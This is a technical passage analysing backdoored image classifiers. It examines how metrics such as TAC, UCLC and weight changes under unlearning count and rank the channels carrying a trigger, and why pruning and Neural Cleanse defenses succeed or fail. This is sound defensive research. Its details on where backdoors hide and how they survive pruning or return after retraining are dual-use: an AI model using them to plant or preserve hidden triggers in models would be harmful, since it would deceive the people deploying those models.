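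Across attacks and detection methods, the top-2 mean had a correlation of 0.71 with detection performance, so it accounts for about half of the variation. The mean indicates how strong the response was, but not whether it was concentrated, because the values after the top two could drop sharply or stay nearly as high.

Zhang and colleagues also compared complete sorted profiles under two training methods. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights at which the training error stays low even after the most harmful small change to them:

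minimize over the weights: the largest error within a small distance of those weights

Compared with ordinary training on the same kind of poisoned data, SAM raised the high TAC values substantially and sometimes lowered the low ones, making the profile as a whole steeper. Each network's channels were sorted separately, so the channel at rank 1 under SAM may not correspond to the channel at rank 1 under ordinary training.

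The training method could change the counts considerably. In the worked profile, doubling the five largest gaps and halving the 457 smallest would lower the participation ratio from 38 to 15 and the 90% count from 367 to 167. Because steepness depends partly on training, a comparison of attacks should use the same training method for all of them. Zhang and colleagues also show sorted curves without reporting cumulative shares.

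### What the largest value measures

The benchmark of Tajalli and colleagues measures ten attacks under a common procedure, but for TAC it reports only the largest value in the final convolutional layer. These are some of the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Training images poisoned | Largest TAC | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 3.90 | 100% |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 8.03 | 100% |
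| WaNet | 5% | 10.7 | 98.5% |
| Grond | 5% | 2.43 | 92.9% |
| DFBA | none | 413 | 100% |

The maximum gaps in this table don't rank backdoors from spread-out to concentrated, even though DFBA uses one channel per layer and has by far the largest value. Each maximum describes only one channel. A layer with one gap of 10 and 511 gaps of zero has the same maximum as a layer with 512 gaps of 10, although their participation ratios are 1 and 512. Multiplying every gap by 100 also raises the maximum a hundredfold but leaves the steepness unchanged.

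DFBA's largest TAC on CIFAR-10 was 413 in ResNet-18 but only 5.67 in VGG16, another convolutional network. The VGG16 value is lower than WaNet's in ResNet-18. DFBA is designed to be equally concentrated in both networks, so the difference must come from something else, such as the scale of the activations.

The maximum also depends on the dataset. For BadNets at 5% poisoning, it was 3.90 on CIFAR-10, 7.32 on CIFAR-100 and 21.34 on Tiny-ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet's larger images produce larger feature maps, which can raise TAC on their own. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so map size can't explain the increase between those two datasets.

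The two BadNets rows are harder to interpret. Poisoning fewer images doubled the largest TAC, far more than the 16.5% by which TAC typically varied between training seeds. Blend, WaNet, Adap-Blend and DFST (which changes the image's style) also had higher values at the lower poisoning rate, while BppAttack, Adap-Patch, Grond and the clean-label attack Narcissus had lower values. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe a noticeable decline in TAC when both the poisoning rate and trigger strength decrease. Changing both at once may explain some of the disagreement, and the nine attacks in the benchmark suggest that the poisoning rate alone has no consistent effect.

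Averaging over all channels creates the opposite problem, as with DFBA's mean TAC-UCLC Product. If one of 512 channels has a gap of 413 and the others have none, the mean is only 0.81.

The maximum and the mean are more informative together. Dividing the sum of the gaps by the largest gap gives the number of channels, each with that largest gap, that would add up to the same total. It is 1 for the single responding channel, 512 for the flat layer and 14.6 for the worked profile. Other researchers could calculate it, or the complete cumulative share, from the activation changes stored with the benchmark.

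### Concentrated and spread-out backdoors

DFBA and Grond come close to the two extremes, a response concentrated in one channel and a response spread over many. Every measure in this section except the 90% count of summed gaps and the plain average should make DFBA's single channel obvious. Xu, Liu, Koffas and Picek designed Grond's training to spread the response over many channels. When the gaps have no sharp drop, the number of "backdoor channels" depends almost entirely on the counting rule.

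A low maximum does not by itself identify this extreme. Grond's maximum of 2.43 is not far below Blend's 3.05 at the same poisoning rate, and Adap-Blend's was lower still, at 2.14. Adap-Blend's success rate was only 53.9%, so its maximum may be low because the network had not fully learned the backdoor.

It is unclear whether spreading the response makes an attack less effective. Tajalli and colleagues picked out the models with the best trade-offs between a high success rate and a low combined score for TAC, UCLC and TUP. Of these, the two with the lowest scores were Grond models trained on CIFAR-10, with success rates of 76.6% and 92.9%. The ones with success rates close to 100% had higher scores. However, Xu, Liu, Koffas and Picek measured a success rate of 98.04% for Grond at 5% poisoning, so any loss in success rate may be small when training goes well.

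Averaging over images can also make a backdoor look spread out. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* justifies the average on the grounds that the same trigger tends to activate similar neurons in different images. That may be less true of some attacks. In the benchmark's t-SNE plots, WaNet's triggered images cluster by original class, which could mean that the trigger affects partly different channels in each class. The clusters could also reflect features of the original class that the trigger leaves in place.

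Suppose each of the nine original classes had its own five channels, and the trigger changed only those five, each by 9, on images from that class. The profile averaged over equal numbers of images from each class would have 45 gaps of 1 and a participation ratio of 45, while the profile for any single class would have a ratio of 5. Calculating the profile separately for each original class would therefore distinguish this case from a backdoor that uses all 45 channels on every image.

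## Counting the channels that account for the trigger response

A ranked profile shows how strongly each channel responds to the trigger, but not how many channels the attack needs. A statement such as "twenty channels account for the backdoor" could refer to any of three numbers:

- The share count is the number of top-ranked channels that hold a set share of the layer's total gap, such as 90%.
- The keep count is the number of top-ranked channels that are enough for the attack to work when the researcher masks all the others in the layer.
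- The removal count is the number of channels that the researcher must remove, starting from the top, before the attack fails.

The researcher can compute the share count directly from the activation gaps, but has to alter the network and measure the attack success rate again to get the keep count and the removal count.

### Two channels to keep, 27 to remove

Suppose a network scores frog 5 points above airplane on a clean image of a frog. The trigger acts through 43 channels that are inactive on clean images. Three of them each add 4 points to airplane's score relative to frog's, and the other 40 each add 0.3. Together they add 24 points, so airplane wins by 19.

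Two of the strong channels add 8 points, which is enough to overcome frog's lead, so the keep count is 2. Removing all three strong channels doesn't stop the attack, because the forty weak ones still add 12 points. The researcher also has to remove 24 weak channels, which leaves 16 × 0.3 = 4.8 points, so the removal count is 27. The share count is 3 for half of the total and 35 for 90%.

When the contributions simply add up like this, all three counts come from the same cumulative sum. Let T be the total contribution, m the lead that the attack must overcome, and S(k) the sum of the k largest contributions:

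keep count = smallest k for which S(k) > m

removal count = smallest k for which S(k) > T − m

The keep count is the number of channels needed to exceed a share m/T of the total, and the removal count is the number needed to exceed a share 1 − m/T. In the example, these shares are 21% and 79%.

The removal count depends on the strength of the attack as well as on how widely the response is spread. Doubling every contribution doesn't change the shape of the profile, but it lowers the keep count from 2 to 1 and raises the removal count from 27 to 35. If the attack barely succeeds, the keep count becomes the larger of the two. With the original contributions and a frog lead of 23 points, the attack would need 40 channels, and removing one would stop it.

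Images also differ in how large a lead the trigger has to overcome. Suppose the original contributions are the same on four images, where the true class leads by 2, 5, 7 and 11 points:

| Lead to overcome | Keep count | Removal count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 37 |
| 5 | 2 | 27 |
| 7 | 2 | 20 |
| 11 | 3 | 7 |

The attack success rate on these images falls to 75% after 7 channels are removed, 50% after 20, 25% after 27 and zero after 37. The number of channels a researcher reports therefore depends on the success rate at which they consider the attack defeated. Plotting the success rate against the number of channels removed avoids choosing one stopping point.

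### One percent to keep, thirty percent to remove

*Neural Cleanse* contains an example of this difference. Wang and colleagues ranked the units in the second-to-last layer of their backdoored networks by activation gap. When they kept the top 1% and set the others to zero, the attack still worked. But when they pruned their traffic-sign network from the top of the ranking, they had to remove about 30% of the units to bring the attack success rate close to zero, which reduced clean accuracy by 5.06%.

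The handwritten-digit network (MNIST) and one of the face-recognition networks (PubFig) gave similar results, with pruning of 10% to 30% reducing attack success to zero. The layer widths turn these percentages into approximate numbers of units:

| Network | Units in the layer | Top 1% | Units pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 512 | 5 | 154 |
| MNIST (digits) | 512 | 5 | 51 to 154 |
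| PubFig (faces) | 4,096 | 41 | 410 to 1,229 |

In the traffic-sign network, the researchers therefore had to remove about 30 times as many units as were enough to keep the attack working. In their YouTube Face network, the top 1% of 160 units would be one or two.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to "massive redundancy in neural pathways". After they remove the top 1% of neurons, lower-ranked ones can still set off the backdoor. They note that earlier work on network compression also found high redundancy.

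The units in this layer feed the class scores directly and do not feed each other, so removing five of them leaves the activations of the other 507 unchanged. "Redundancy" here therefore means that the lower-ranked units were already contributing to the attack, like the forty weak channels in the example, rather than taking over when the top ones were removed.

The two tests also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues ranked units for pruning using a reversed trigger, which may not give the same order as the real one. They also ranked units by gap alone, so some of the 154 units may have had large gaps but little effect on the prediction. Pruning units in order of their effect might have stopped the attack after fewer removals.

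These results are for dense layers, so they don't count convolutional channels. Each of the 512 dense units in the traffic-sign network can combine signals from all 128 channels of the last convolutional layer, so five units could depend on anywhere from one channel to all 128. ResNet-18 also has 512 values before its classifier, but this is a coincidence, and the 1% result does not imply that five of its channels would be enough.

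### How much each final channel contributes

In a network with global average pooling before the final linear layer, a researcher can calculate exactly how much each channel contributes to the attack. For one image, let:

- z(k) be the mean of channel k's feature map on the clean image.
- z′(k) be its mean on the triggered copy.
- g(k) = z′(k) − z(k) be the pooled signed gap.
- w(t, k) and w(c, k) be the weights from channel k to the target class t and the true class c.
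- b(t) and b(c) be the biases of those classes.

The target's score on the clean image is b(t) + Σ w(t, k) × z(k), where the sum runs over all channels. Subtracting the same expression for the true class gives the target's lead, which is negative if the network classifies the clean image correctly:

clean lead = b(t) − b(c) + Σ [w(t, k) − w(c, k)] × z(k)

The lead on the triggered copy has the same form:

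triggered lead = b(t) − b(c) + Σ [w(t, k) − w(c, k)] × z′(k)

Subtracting the clean lead from the triggered lead cancels the biases and leaves:

change in lead = Σ [w(t, k) − w(c, k)] × g(k)

Each term in the sum is one channel's contribution. The formula is exact because everything after the pooling is linear. It also holds for averages over images with the same true class, using the average signed gap. Images from several classes need a separate calculation for each true class, because w(c, k) changes with the class.

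The target class must also score higher than every other class. If the trigger raises airplane above frog but raises truck even higher, an attack targeting airplane fails. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* accounts for this in searching for the smallest shift in the final channel values that would make the model classify every clean image as a given class. For each image, it compares that class with each of the others, using the same differences between weights. Its conditions leave out the biases, which affect the class's lead over another class even though they cancel when computing the change in that lead.

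The next table applies the formula to five invented channels on an image of a frog, with airplane as the target. The trigger does not affect any other channels.

| Channel | Pooled signed gap | Weight to airplane | Weight to frog | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

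Channel 1 has the largest gap but contributes nothing to the attack, because it raises both scores equally. Channel 2 has the second-largest gap and works against the attack. Channel 4 helps the attack by becoming less active, since its activation is evidence for frog.

The contributions add up to 4.6. If frog's original lead was 4 points, the attack succeeds by 0.6. The keep count and removal count then depend on how the researcher ranks the channels:

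| Ranking | Keep count | Removal count |
|---|---|---|
| By absolute gap | 5 | 3 |
| By contribution | 2 | 1 |

These counts assume that the researcher removes a channel by restoring its clean value. If channels are removed in order of gap, the first removal has no effect. The second raises the total contribution from 4.6 to 5.8, which makes the attack stronger, and only the third stops it.

Ranking by TAC can also select another kind of irrelevant channel. If the trigger only moves an activation to another position, TAC is large but the pooled gap is zero, so the channel contributes nothing at the final layer.

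Negative contributions can also push the share of a group of channels above 100%. Channels 3, 4 and 5 together contribute 5.8, or 126% of the net total of 4.6. A researcher can avoid this by dividing by the sum of the positive contributions and reporting the negative ones separately.

The same calculation does not work for earlier layers, where later ReLUs make the effects of channels depend on each other. Suppose a later channel computes ReLU(x + y − 3), and the trigger raises both x and y from 0 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but restoring either input to 0 returns the output to 0, so each input seems to account for the whole response when tested alone. The removal count is 1 and the keep count is 2, and neither count follows from the relative sizes of the gaps.

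### Replacing a channel with zero or its clean value

Removing a channel means replacing its activation with something else. If r(k) is the replacement for channel k, the target's lead on the triggered image becomes:

new lead = triggered lead − Σ [w(t, k) − w(c, k)] × [z′(k) − r(k)]

The sum runs over the removed channels. If r(k) is the channel's value on the clean copy of the same image, the subtraction removes exactly the contribution in the previous formula. If r(k) is zero, the subtraction also removes the channel's contribution on the clean image, including evidence for the true class.

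This can change whether the attack succeeds. Suppose airplane leads frog by 0.5 on a triggered image. Channel T detects the trigger and has an activation of 2, compared with 0 on the clean copy, and its weight to airplane is 1 higher than its weight to frog. Channel F carries evidence for frogs and has an activation of 4, compared with 3 on the clean copy. Its weight to airplane is 1 lower than its weight to frog. Averaged over all clean images, T has an activation of 0 and F has an activation of 0.5. The researcher removes both channels:

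| Replacement | Value for T | Value for F | Airplane's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Mean over all clean images | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Clean copy of the same image | 0 | 3 | −0.5 |

Only the last replacement stops the attack. With zero, the loss of evidence for frog outweighs the loss of the trigger signal, so airplane's lead grows. The clean mean has a similar problem here because it averages over all classes. Averaging over frogs alone would usually give a result closer to the clean copy's.

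Zero is still the right replacement value for testing a defense that deletes channels, since deleting a channel sets its activation to zero. The activation from the clean copy of the same image is better for counting the channels that carry the trigger's effect, because it reverses only what the trigger changed. The channel's mean activation on clean images is a compromise when paired images are unavailable.

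The choice matters even more for the keep count, because the researcher replaces almost the whole layer. In the example with 43 channels, masking the other channels with zero would remove frog's 5-point lead. If all the classes had equal biases, a single weak channel adding 0.3 to airplane's score relative to every other class would be enough to make the network predict airplane, and the keep count would fall from 2 to 1. On clean images, every channel would be at zero, so the network would predict the class with the highest bias. If that class were airplane, the network would predict airplane for every clean image too.

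The 1% result in *Neural Cleanse* comes from this kind of test, with about 507 of the 512 units in the traffic-sign network set to zero. The top units' average activation was about seven times as high on triggered images as on clean ones, but the result doesn't show that these units could have overcome the normal evidence for the true class. Wang and colleagues report neither an attack success rate for this test nor the masked network's predictions on clean images, so the test may understate how many units the attack needs under normal conditions.

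Setting a filter's weights to zero does not always set its channel to zero. If batch normalization follows, it turns the filter's zero output into the constant β − γμ/σ, where μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. With μ = −2, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, the channel has a value of 2 on every image. The trigger can no longer affect the channel through that filter, but the constant still affects the class scores. Researchers should therefore report whether they set values to zero before or after batch normalization.

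### Removing convolutional channels

Xu, Liu, Koffas and Picek tested the effect of removing convolutional channels, using the real trigger. They set a channel's weights to zero if its TAC exceeded a threshold, and repeated this with different thresholds. For all ten existing attacks they tested, they found a threshold that gave a low attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy high. This is good evidence that the channels with the highest TAC accounted for much of the trigger's effect and that the network could classify clean images without them.

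However, they plot the results against the TAC threshold, not the number of channels removed. A threshold of 5 might remove three channels in one network and 60 in another, so other researchers can't use the thresholds to compare how many channels were removed. Reporting that number at each threshold would solve this problem.

Their own attack, Grond, gave a different result. Removing the channels with high TAC also lowered clean accuracy, which they take as evidence that the backdoor is spread over more channels and is hard to separate from normal features. The result shows that the high-TAC channels matter for clean images, but it is weaker evidence about how many channels the attack uses, because a backdoor could be concentrated in a few channels that the network also needs for ordinary classification.

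*Robust Backdoor Removal* fixed the share of channels instead. It pruned 20% of them, which would be about 102 of the 512 final channels in ResNet-18, in the order given by its estimate of the trigger's effect. It also tested the networks again after retraining them on clean images. Two of its six attacks have not come up before: IAB generates a different trigger for each image, and Lira learns a trigger that is hard to see. Before pruning, every attack had a success rate of at least 97%. Afterward, the success rates were:

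| Attack | CIFAR-10, pruned | CIFAR-10, pruned and retrained | GTSRB, pruned | GTSRB, pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 37.74% | 100.00% | 0.30% | 98.81% |
| Trojan | 69.89% | 97.86% | 45.74% | 99.20% |
| Blend | 43.56% | 41.59% | 56.08% | 81.07% |
| WaNet | 36.99% | 20.22% | 69.98% | 47.00% |
| IAB | 0.32% | 1.54% | 31.11% | 11.85% |
| Lira | 87.60% | 26.02% | 6.49% | 14.04% |

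Removing the same share of channels almost eliminated IAB on CIFAR-10 but left Lira with a success rate of 87.60%. On GTSRB, Lira was much weaker than IAB after pruning. The number of channels that must be removed to stop a given attack evidently varies by dataset, though errors in the estimated ranking may explain some of the variation.

The BadNets results on GTSRB show another limit of removal counts. Pruning the top 20% of channels reduced the attack's success rate to 0.30%, but retraining on clean images brought it back to 98.81%. Clean images can't teach a network a trigger, so the pruned network must still have contained enough of the backdoor for retraining to restore it. The remaining channels may have carried the trigger signal too weakly to change the prediction, or the pruned channels may have recovered during retraining if nothing kept them at zero. A removal count therefore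 measures how many channels the attack needs in the current network, which can be fewer than the number that contain traces of the backdoor.

### What a reported count should include

The same network can produce very different counts, so a number of channels means little without the choices behind it. The table lists what a report should state and fills in each item for the pruned traffic-sign network in *Neural Cleanse*:

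| Item | Traffic-sign network in *Neural Cleanse* |
|---|---|
| Layer and width | Second-to-last layer, 512 dense units |
| Statistic | Difference in activation between clean and triggered images, using a reversed trigger |
| Normalization | None mentioned |
| Counting rule | Remove units from the top until the reversed trigger stops working |
| Replacement value | Zero |
| Attack success before and after | 97.40%, then nearly 0% |
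| Clean accuracy | 96.51% before pruning, reduced by 5.06% |
| Random-channel control | None reported |

Clean accuracy shows whether removing the channels stopped the attack or just broke the network. The attack success rate can fall to zero because the network now classifies almost every image as a truck. For the same reason, a keep test should report how often the masked network assigns clean images to the target class.

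The random-channel control repeats the test with the same number of randomly chosen channels. Suppose the 43 channels in the earlier example belong to a layer of 512. Removing the top 27 lowers the total contribution from 24 to 4.8, while removing 27 at random lowers it to 22.7 on average. The attack fails without the top 27 but almost certainly still works without the random 27, so the ranking has identified channels that matter to the attack. If removing equally few random channels also stopped the attack, the count would be little evidence that the top-ranked channels matter more than the others.

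One random set can be misleading, so the researcher should draw several and report the range of results. Channels with large gaps may also be unusually active on clean images, so removing them would disrupt the network more than removing typical channels. For a stricter control, the researcher can draw random channels whose average activation on clean images is similar to that of the large-gap channels. In the control for a keep test, the researcher keeps the same number of random channels and masks the rest. This shows how often the network would predict the target class simply because the evidence for the true class is gone.

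## Ranking channels when the true trigger is unknown

A defender without the trigger has to rank the channels by a substitute for the activation difference and hope that the order is similar to the one the true trigger would give. Researchers can test a substitute on networks they backdoored themselves, where they can calculate both rankings.

### Judging a substitute

The top-K overlap is the share of the true top K channels that are also in the substitute's top K. Two random rankings of 512 channels overlap by K/512 on average, so an overlap of 50% is well above chance for K = 5 but no better than chance for K = 256.

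A rank correlation compares the complete lists. Spearman's version is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of channels and d is the difference between a channel's two ranks. This measure gives the hundreds of channels that barely respond as much weight as the few at the top. A substitute that moved the top five of 512 channels to the bottom and kept the others in order would be useless for finding those five, yet its correlation would still be 0.94. The correlation would be only about 0.03 on average for a substitute that ranked the top five correctly and shuffled the other 507, even though it would be ideal for finding the top five.

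An ordinary linear correlation between the two scores has the opposite weakness. One channel with very large values on both scores can produce a high correlation even if the scores are unrelated across the other 511 channels.

The last test is to remove the top channels in the substitute's ranking and measure the attack success rate with the real trigger. The researcher should compare the result with the random-channel control and with the result of removing the same number of channels from the top of the true ranking.

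### Reversed triggers

The most direct substitute for the trigger is an approximation of it. Wang and colleagues search for a pattern Δ and a mask m that controls how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel:

new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × Δ

For a suspected target class, they choose m and Δ to minimize:

classification error with that class as the label + λ × sum of the mask values

The first term pushes the pattern to make the network assign clean images to the class, and the second keeps the mask small. They adjust λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the clean images. They repeat the search for every class and look for one with an unusually small mask, since a backdoor lets a small change move images into its target class. This method identified the target class in all six of their backdoored networks, but it also flagged 23 classes that were not targets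 in the YouTube Face network and one in another network.

The defender can then rank neurons by their activation gap under the reversed trigger. To test whether the reversed trigger activates the right neurons, Wang and colleagues took the top 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer and averaged their activations over 1,000 clean images, 1,000 with the reversed trigger and 1,000 with the original trigger. The Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark networks are face-recognition models with a Trojan backdoor. The last column gives the rise in activation under the reversed trigger as a share of the rise under the original.

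| Network | Clean | Reversed trigger | Original trigger | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 85% |
| GTSRB | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 | 87% |
| YouTube Face | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 | 84% |
| PubFig | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 | 68% |
| Trojan Square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 | 40% |
| Trojan Watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 | 45% |

The reversed trigger clearly activates the backdoor neurons in the four BadNets models. But these averages don't measure top-K overlap, because the reversed trigger might activate other neurons more strongly.

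The weaker match in the Trojan models matters for pruning. In the traffic-sign network, the success rates of both triggers fell together as Wang and colleagues removed neurons. In Trojan Square, removing 30% of the neurons reduced the reversed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender would see only the 10.1% and might conclude that the backdoor was nearly gone.

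The reversed trigger for Trojan Square was in a different part of the image from the original, and its mask added up to 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan attack, which ties a trigger to chosen neurons, unavoidably affects other neurons, so a wider range of patterns can set off the backdoor. The search finds the smallest such pattern, which need not activate the same neurons as the attacker's trigger.

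Retraining depends less on how closely the reversed trigger matches the original. Wang and colleagues retrained each network for one pass with the reversed trigger on some of the images and the correct labels on all of them. In Trojan Square, the original trigger's success rate fell from 99.90% to 3.70%. But retraining on clean images alone also reduced it to 10.91%, so the reversed trigger accounts for only part of the drop. In the traffic-sign network, the reversed trigger accounted for nearly all of the drop, with success rates of 0.14% after retraining with it and 95.69% after retraining without it.

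Other kinds of backdoor are harder to reverse:

- When Wang and colleagues put nine triggers for the same class into one traffic-sign network, a single run found only one of them. A ranking based on that run could miss channels that respond only to the others. Three rounds of finding and retraining reduced the success rates of all nine to below 5%.
- In the same kind of network, the target class no longer stood out when the trigger was larger than 14×14 pixels, because the reversed trigger also became large.
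- A trigger that works only on certain original classes requires a search for each pair of classes. With 43 classes, there are 1,806 ordered pairs.

The formula also assumes that the trigger replaces pixels with the same pattern in every image. WaNet's warping changes pixels differently in each image, so no fixed pattern can reproduce it exactly.

### A bound calculated from the weights

UCLC avoids the search for a trigger altogether. It uses only the weights to limit how far a channel's output can move when the image changes by a given distance. Zheng and colleagues derive it one layer at a time:

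1. A linear layer turns an input x into Wx + b. For two inputs x and x′, the bias b cancels, and the distance between the outputs is at most ‖W‖ × ‖x − x′‖. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector.
2. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so it contributes a factor of at most 1.
3. Layers 1 to l − 1 together therefore increase the distance by a factor of at most ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W₍l−1₎‖.
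4. Channel k of layer l applies only its own weights, w_k, which add a factor of at most ‖w_k‖.

Multiplying these factors gives:

UCLC of channel k = ‖w_k‖ × ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W₍l−1₎‖

The bound can be loose because it assumes the worst case at every step, while the direction that one layer stretches most may have no effect on the next layer's output. Suppose the first layer triples one input and leaves a second unchanged, so its norm is 3. In the next layer, channel A uses only the tripled value, with a weight of 1, and channel B uses only the unchanged value, with a weight of 2. UCLC is 3 for A and 6 for B, but the true limits are 3 and 2. UCLC therefore ranks B first, although A is more sensitive.

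Convolutions require a further approximation. A convolution from 64 channels to 64 channels on a 32×32 map, written as an ordinary matrix, would have 65,536 rows and columns, or about 4.3 billion entries. Zheng and colleagues instead reshape each channel's filter into a small matrix, with one row for each input channel and one column for each position in the filter, and calculate its spectral norm. They first fold any batch normalization into the filter's weights.

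The result is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. For example, a 3×3 filter with one input channel and nine weights of 1 has a reshaped matrix with a norm of 3, but the filter outputs 9 wherever all nine inputs are 1. The approximation can therefore change the order of the channels as well as their scores.

The evidence that UCLC correlates with TAC comes from scatter plots, one for each layer of Zheng and colleagues' patch-attacked ResNet-18. They describe the correlation as strong, and most of the channels with extremely high TAC also had abnormally high UCLC. The plots cover only one attack, and a few extreme channels could account for much of the correlation.

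The pruning results cover seven attacks. Zheng and colleagues used their threshold of three standard deviations and no images:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 100% | 1.38% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.89% | 1.06% |
| Trojan | 100% | 2.06% |
| Clean-label | 100% | 2.84% |
| Blend | 99.62% | 1.90% |
| IAB | 97.91% | 9.88% |
| WaNet | 99.67% | 0.56% |
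| Average | 98.72% | 2.81% |

Average clean accuracy fell only from 94.03% to 93.36%. The calculation took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. The best threshold depended on the network. About nine standard deviations worked best for VGG-16, but three to four worked reasonably well across the network designs tested.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* reports much worse results for the same method. It also used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and a threshold of three standard deviations, but the average attack success rate after pruning was 29.33%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.73% to 75.73%. WaNet accounts for much of the difference. Its clean accuracy fell to 10.23% and its attack success rate was 100%, so after pruning the network was evidently putting almost every image in the target class. Without WaNet, the average success rate was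 about 15%, still well above the original result. The two papers trained their networks differently and used different BadNets triggers (a small patch in one and a picture of a sunflower in the other). UCLC pruning may depend more on such details than the first results suggest.

### Why successful pruning does not prove that the rankings agree

Even the original results don't show that UCLC ranks channels in the same order as TAC. Suppose 20 channels each add 1 point to the target's score, and the attack succeeds only if they add more than 10 points in total. Removing any ten of them then stops the attack. One method could remove the ten with the largest activation gaps, and another could remove the other ten. Both would reduce the attack success rate to zero, even though their top-10 lists share no channels.

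Pruning in several layers makes this more likely, because removing one early patch detector can stop later channels from responding. The attack would then fail even if UCLC ranked those later channels in a completely different order from TAC.

Pruning can also fail when agreement is good. If 100 channels each carry a little of the attack, a substitute could identify the top 20 perfectly and the attack would still work after those 20 were pruned. The removal test is therefore good evidence that a defense works, but agreement has to be shown by overlap or correlation.

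### Weight changes during unlearning

Another substitute comes from deliberately damaging the network. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, train a copy of the backdoored network to increase its error on clean images until its accuracy falls to about 10%. They call this clean unlearning. A neuron's weight change (NWC) is then:

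NWC = Σ | weight after unlearning − weight before |

The sum covers all the weights leading into the neuron or, in a convolutional layer, all the weights in the filter. If a filter's three weights go from 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, its NWC is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.6.

To test whether damaging a network's performance on clean images can reveal its backdoor, Lin and colleagues also performed poison unlearning, which increases the error on triggered images until the attack stops working. They compared the weight changes from the two procedures in the last convolutional layer of networks with four different backdoors. The changes were positively correlated, so filters that changed a lot in one procedure also tended to change a lot in the other.

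They base their explanation on the activations. Activations on clean images changed only slightly under either procedure, while those on triggered images rose during clean unlearning and fell during poison unlearning. They infer that neurons with high activations on triggered images are the easiest to modify. Raising these activations outweighs the evidence for the correct class, while lowering them disables the attack.

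This connects NWC to the trigger only indirectly, because the correlation is between two sets of weight changes rather than between NWC and activation gaps. Some filters might change more under any kind of retraining. Lin and colleagues find that filters with a higher NWC tend to have higher activations on triggered images, but they also tend to have higher activations on clean images.

Their two-stage defense therefore selects the neurons with the highest NWC and sets only the most-changed weights within them to zero, instead of deleting whole neurons. It then fine-tunes the network on clean images with a penalty on large gradients, which should stop the backdoor from returning. *UNIT* describes the same difficulty with "hybrid" neurons that serve both the backdoor and normal classification, since deleting one lowers clean accuracy and keeping it preserves part of the backdoor. Even a ranking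 that matched TAC exactly would not solve this problem, because TAC doesn't measure how much a neuron contributes to clean accuracy.

*Robust Backdoor Removal* tested a modified version of the defense on CIFAR-10 and found an average attack success rate of 47.38% afterward. It had replaced the second stage with ordinary fine-tuning because the original version lowered accuracy too much. Lin and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning can revive a backdoor.

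### The smallest sufficient shift

*Robust Backdoor Removal* estimates the activation changes directly. It searches for the smallest shift s that, when added to the final channel values of every clean image, would make the model assign all the images to the same class.

For a suspected target class t, let:

- z_i be the list of final channel values for clean image i.
- v_j be the weights to class t minus the weights to another class j.
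- s be the shift, with one number for each channel.

The problem is then:

minimize ½ ‖s‖² subject to v_j · (z_i + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Ignoring biases, each condition requires class t to score at least as high as class j on one image. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, there are 22,500 conditions, nine per image. But s is the same for every image, so a shift large enough for the image on which class j leads by the most is also large enough for the others. If m_j is that largest lead, only nine conditions remain:

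v_j · s ≥ m_j

To solve the problem, give each condition a multiplier λ_j of zero or more and form:

½ ‖s‖² − Σ λ_j (v_j · s − m_j)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives:

s = Σ λ_j v_j

Substituting this back leaves a problem that standard software can solve, with the nine multipliers as the only unknowns. A multiplier is zero if the shift more than satisfies its condition.

With two classes and two channels, if the weight differences are 0.6 and 0.8 and the largest lead is 5, the smallest shift that closes the lead is 3 in the first channel and 4 in the second (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5). A real trigger might instead raise only the first channel, by 10. That adds 6 points and also succeeds, but ranking by the smallest shift puts the second channel first.

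The solution also shows that the method can't find a channel that has the same weight to every class. Such a channel's entry in every v_j is zero, so its shift is zero however large its true gap is. This does no harm when looking for channels that affect the prediction, but it makes the shift a poor match for TAC. Rescaling is also a problem. Multiplying the first channel's activations by ten and dividing its weights by ten would multiply its true gap by ten but reduce its entry in the smallest shift from 3 to about 0.5.

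*Robust Backdoor Removal* argues that the smallest shift should resemble TAC because attackers keep triggers small, which should also keep the resulting changes small. In the earlier comparison by Tajalli and colleagues, however, WaNet changed the pixels least of the three attacks but had the largest late gap, which gives some reason to doubt this argument. Still, *Robust Backdoor Removal* plotted the shift against the average signed change for each final channel on CIFAR-10 and found a strong correlation. Training may have pushed the real changes toward the same weight differences because that raises the target's score efficiently.

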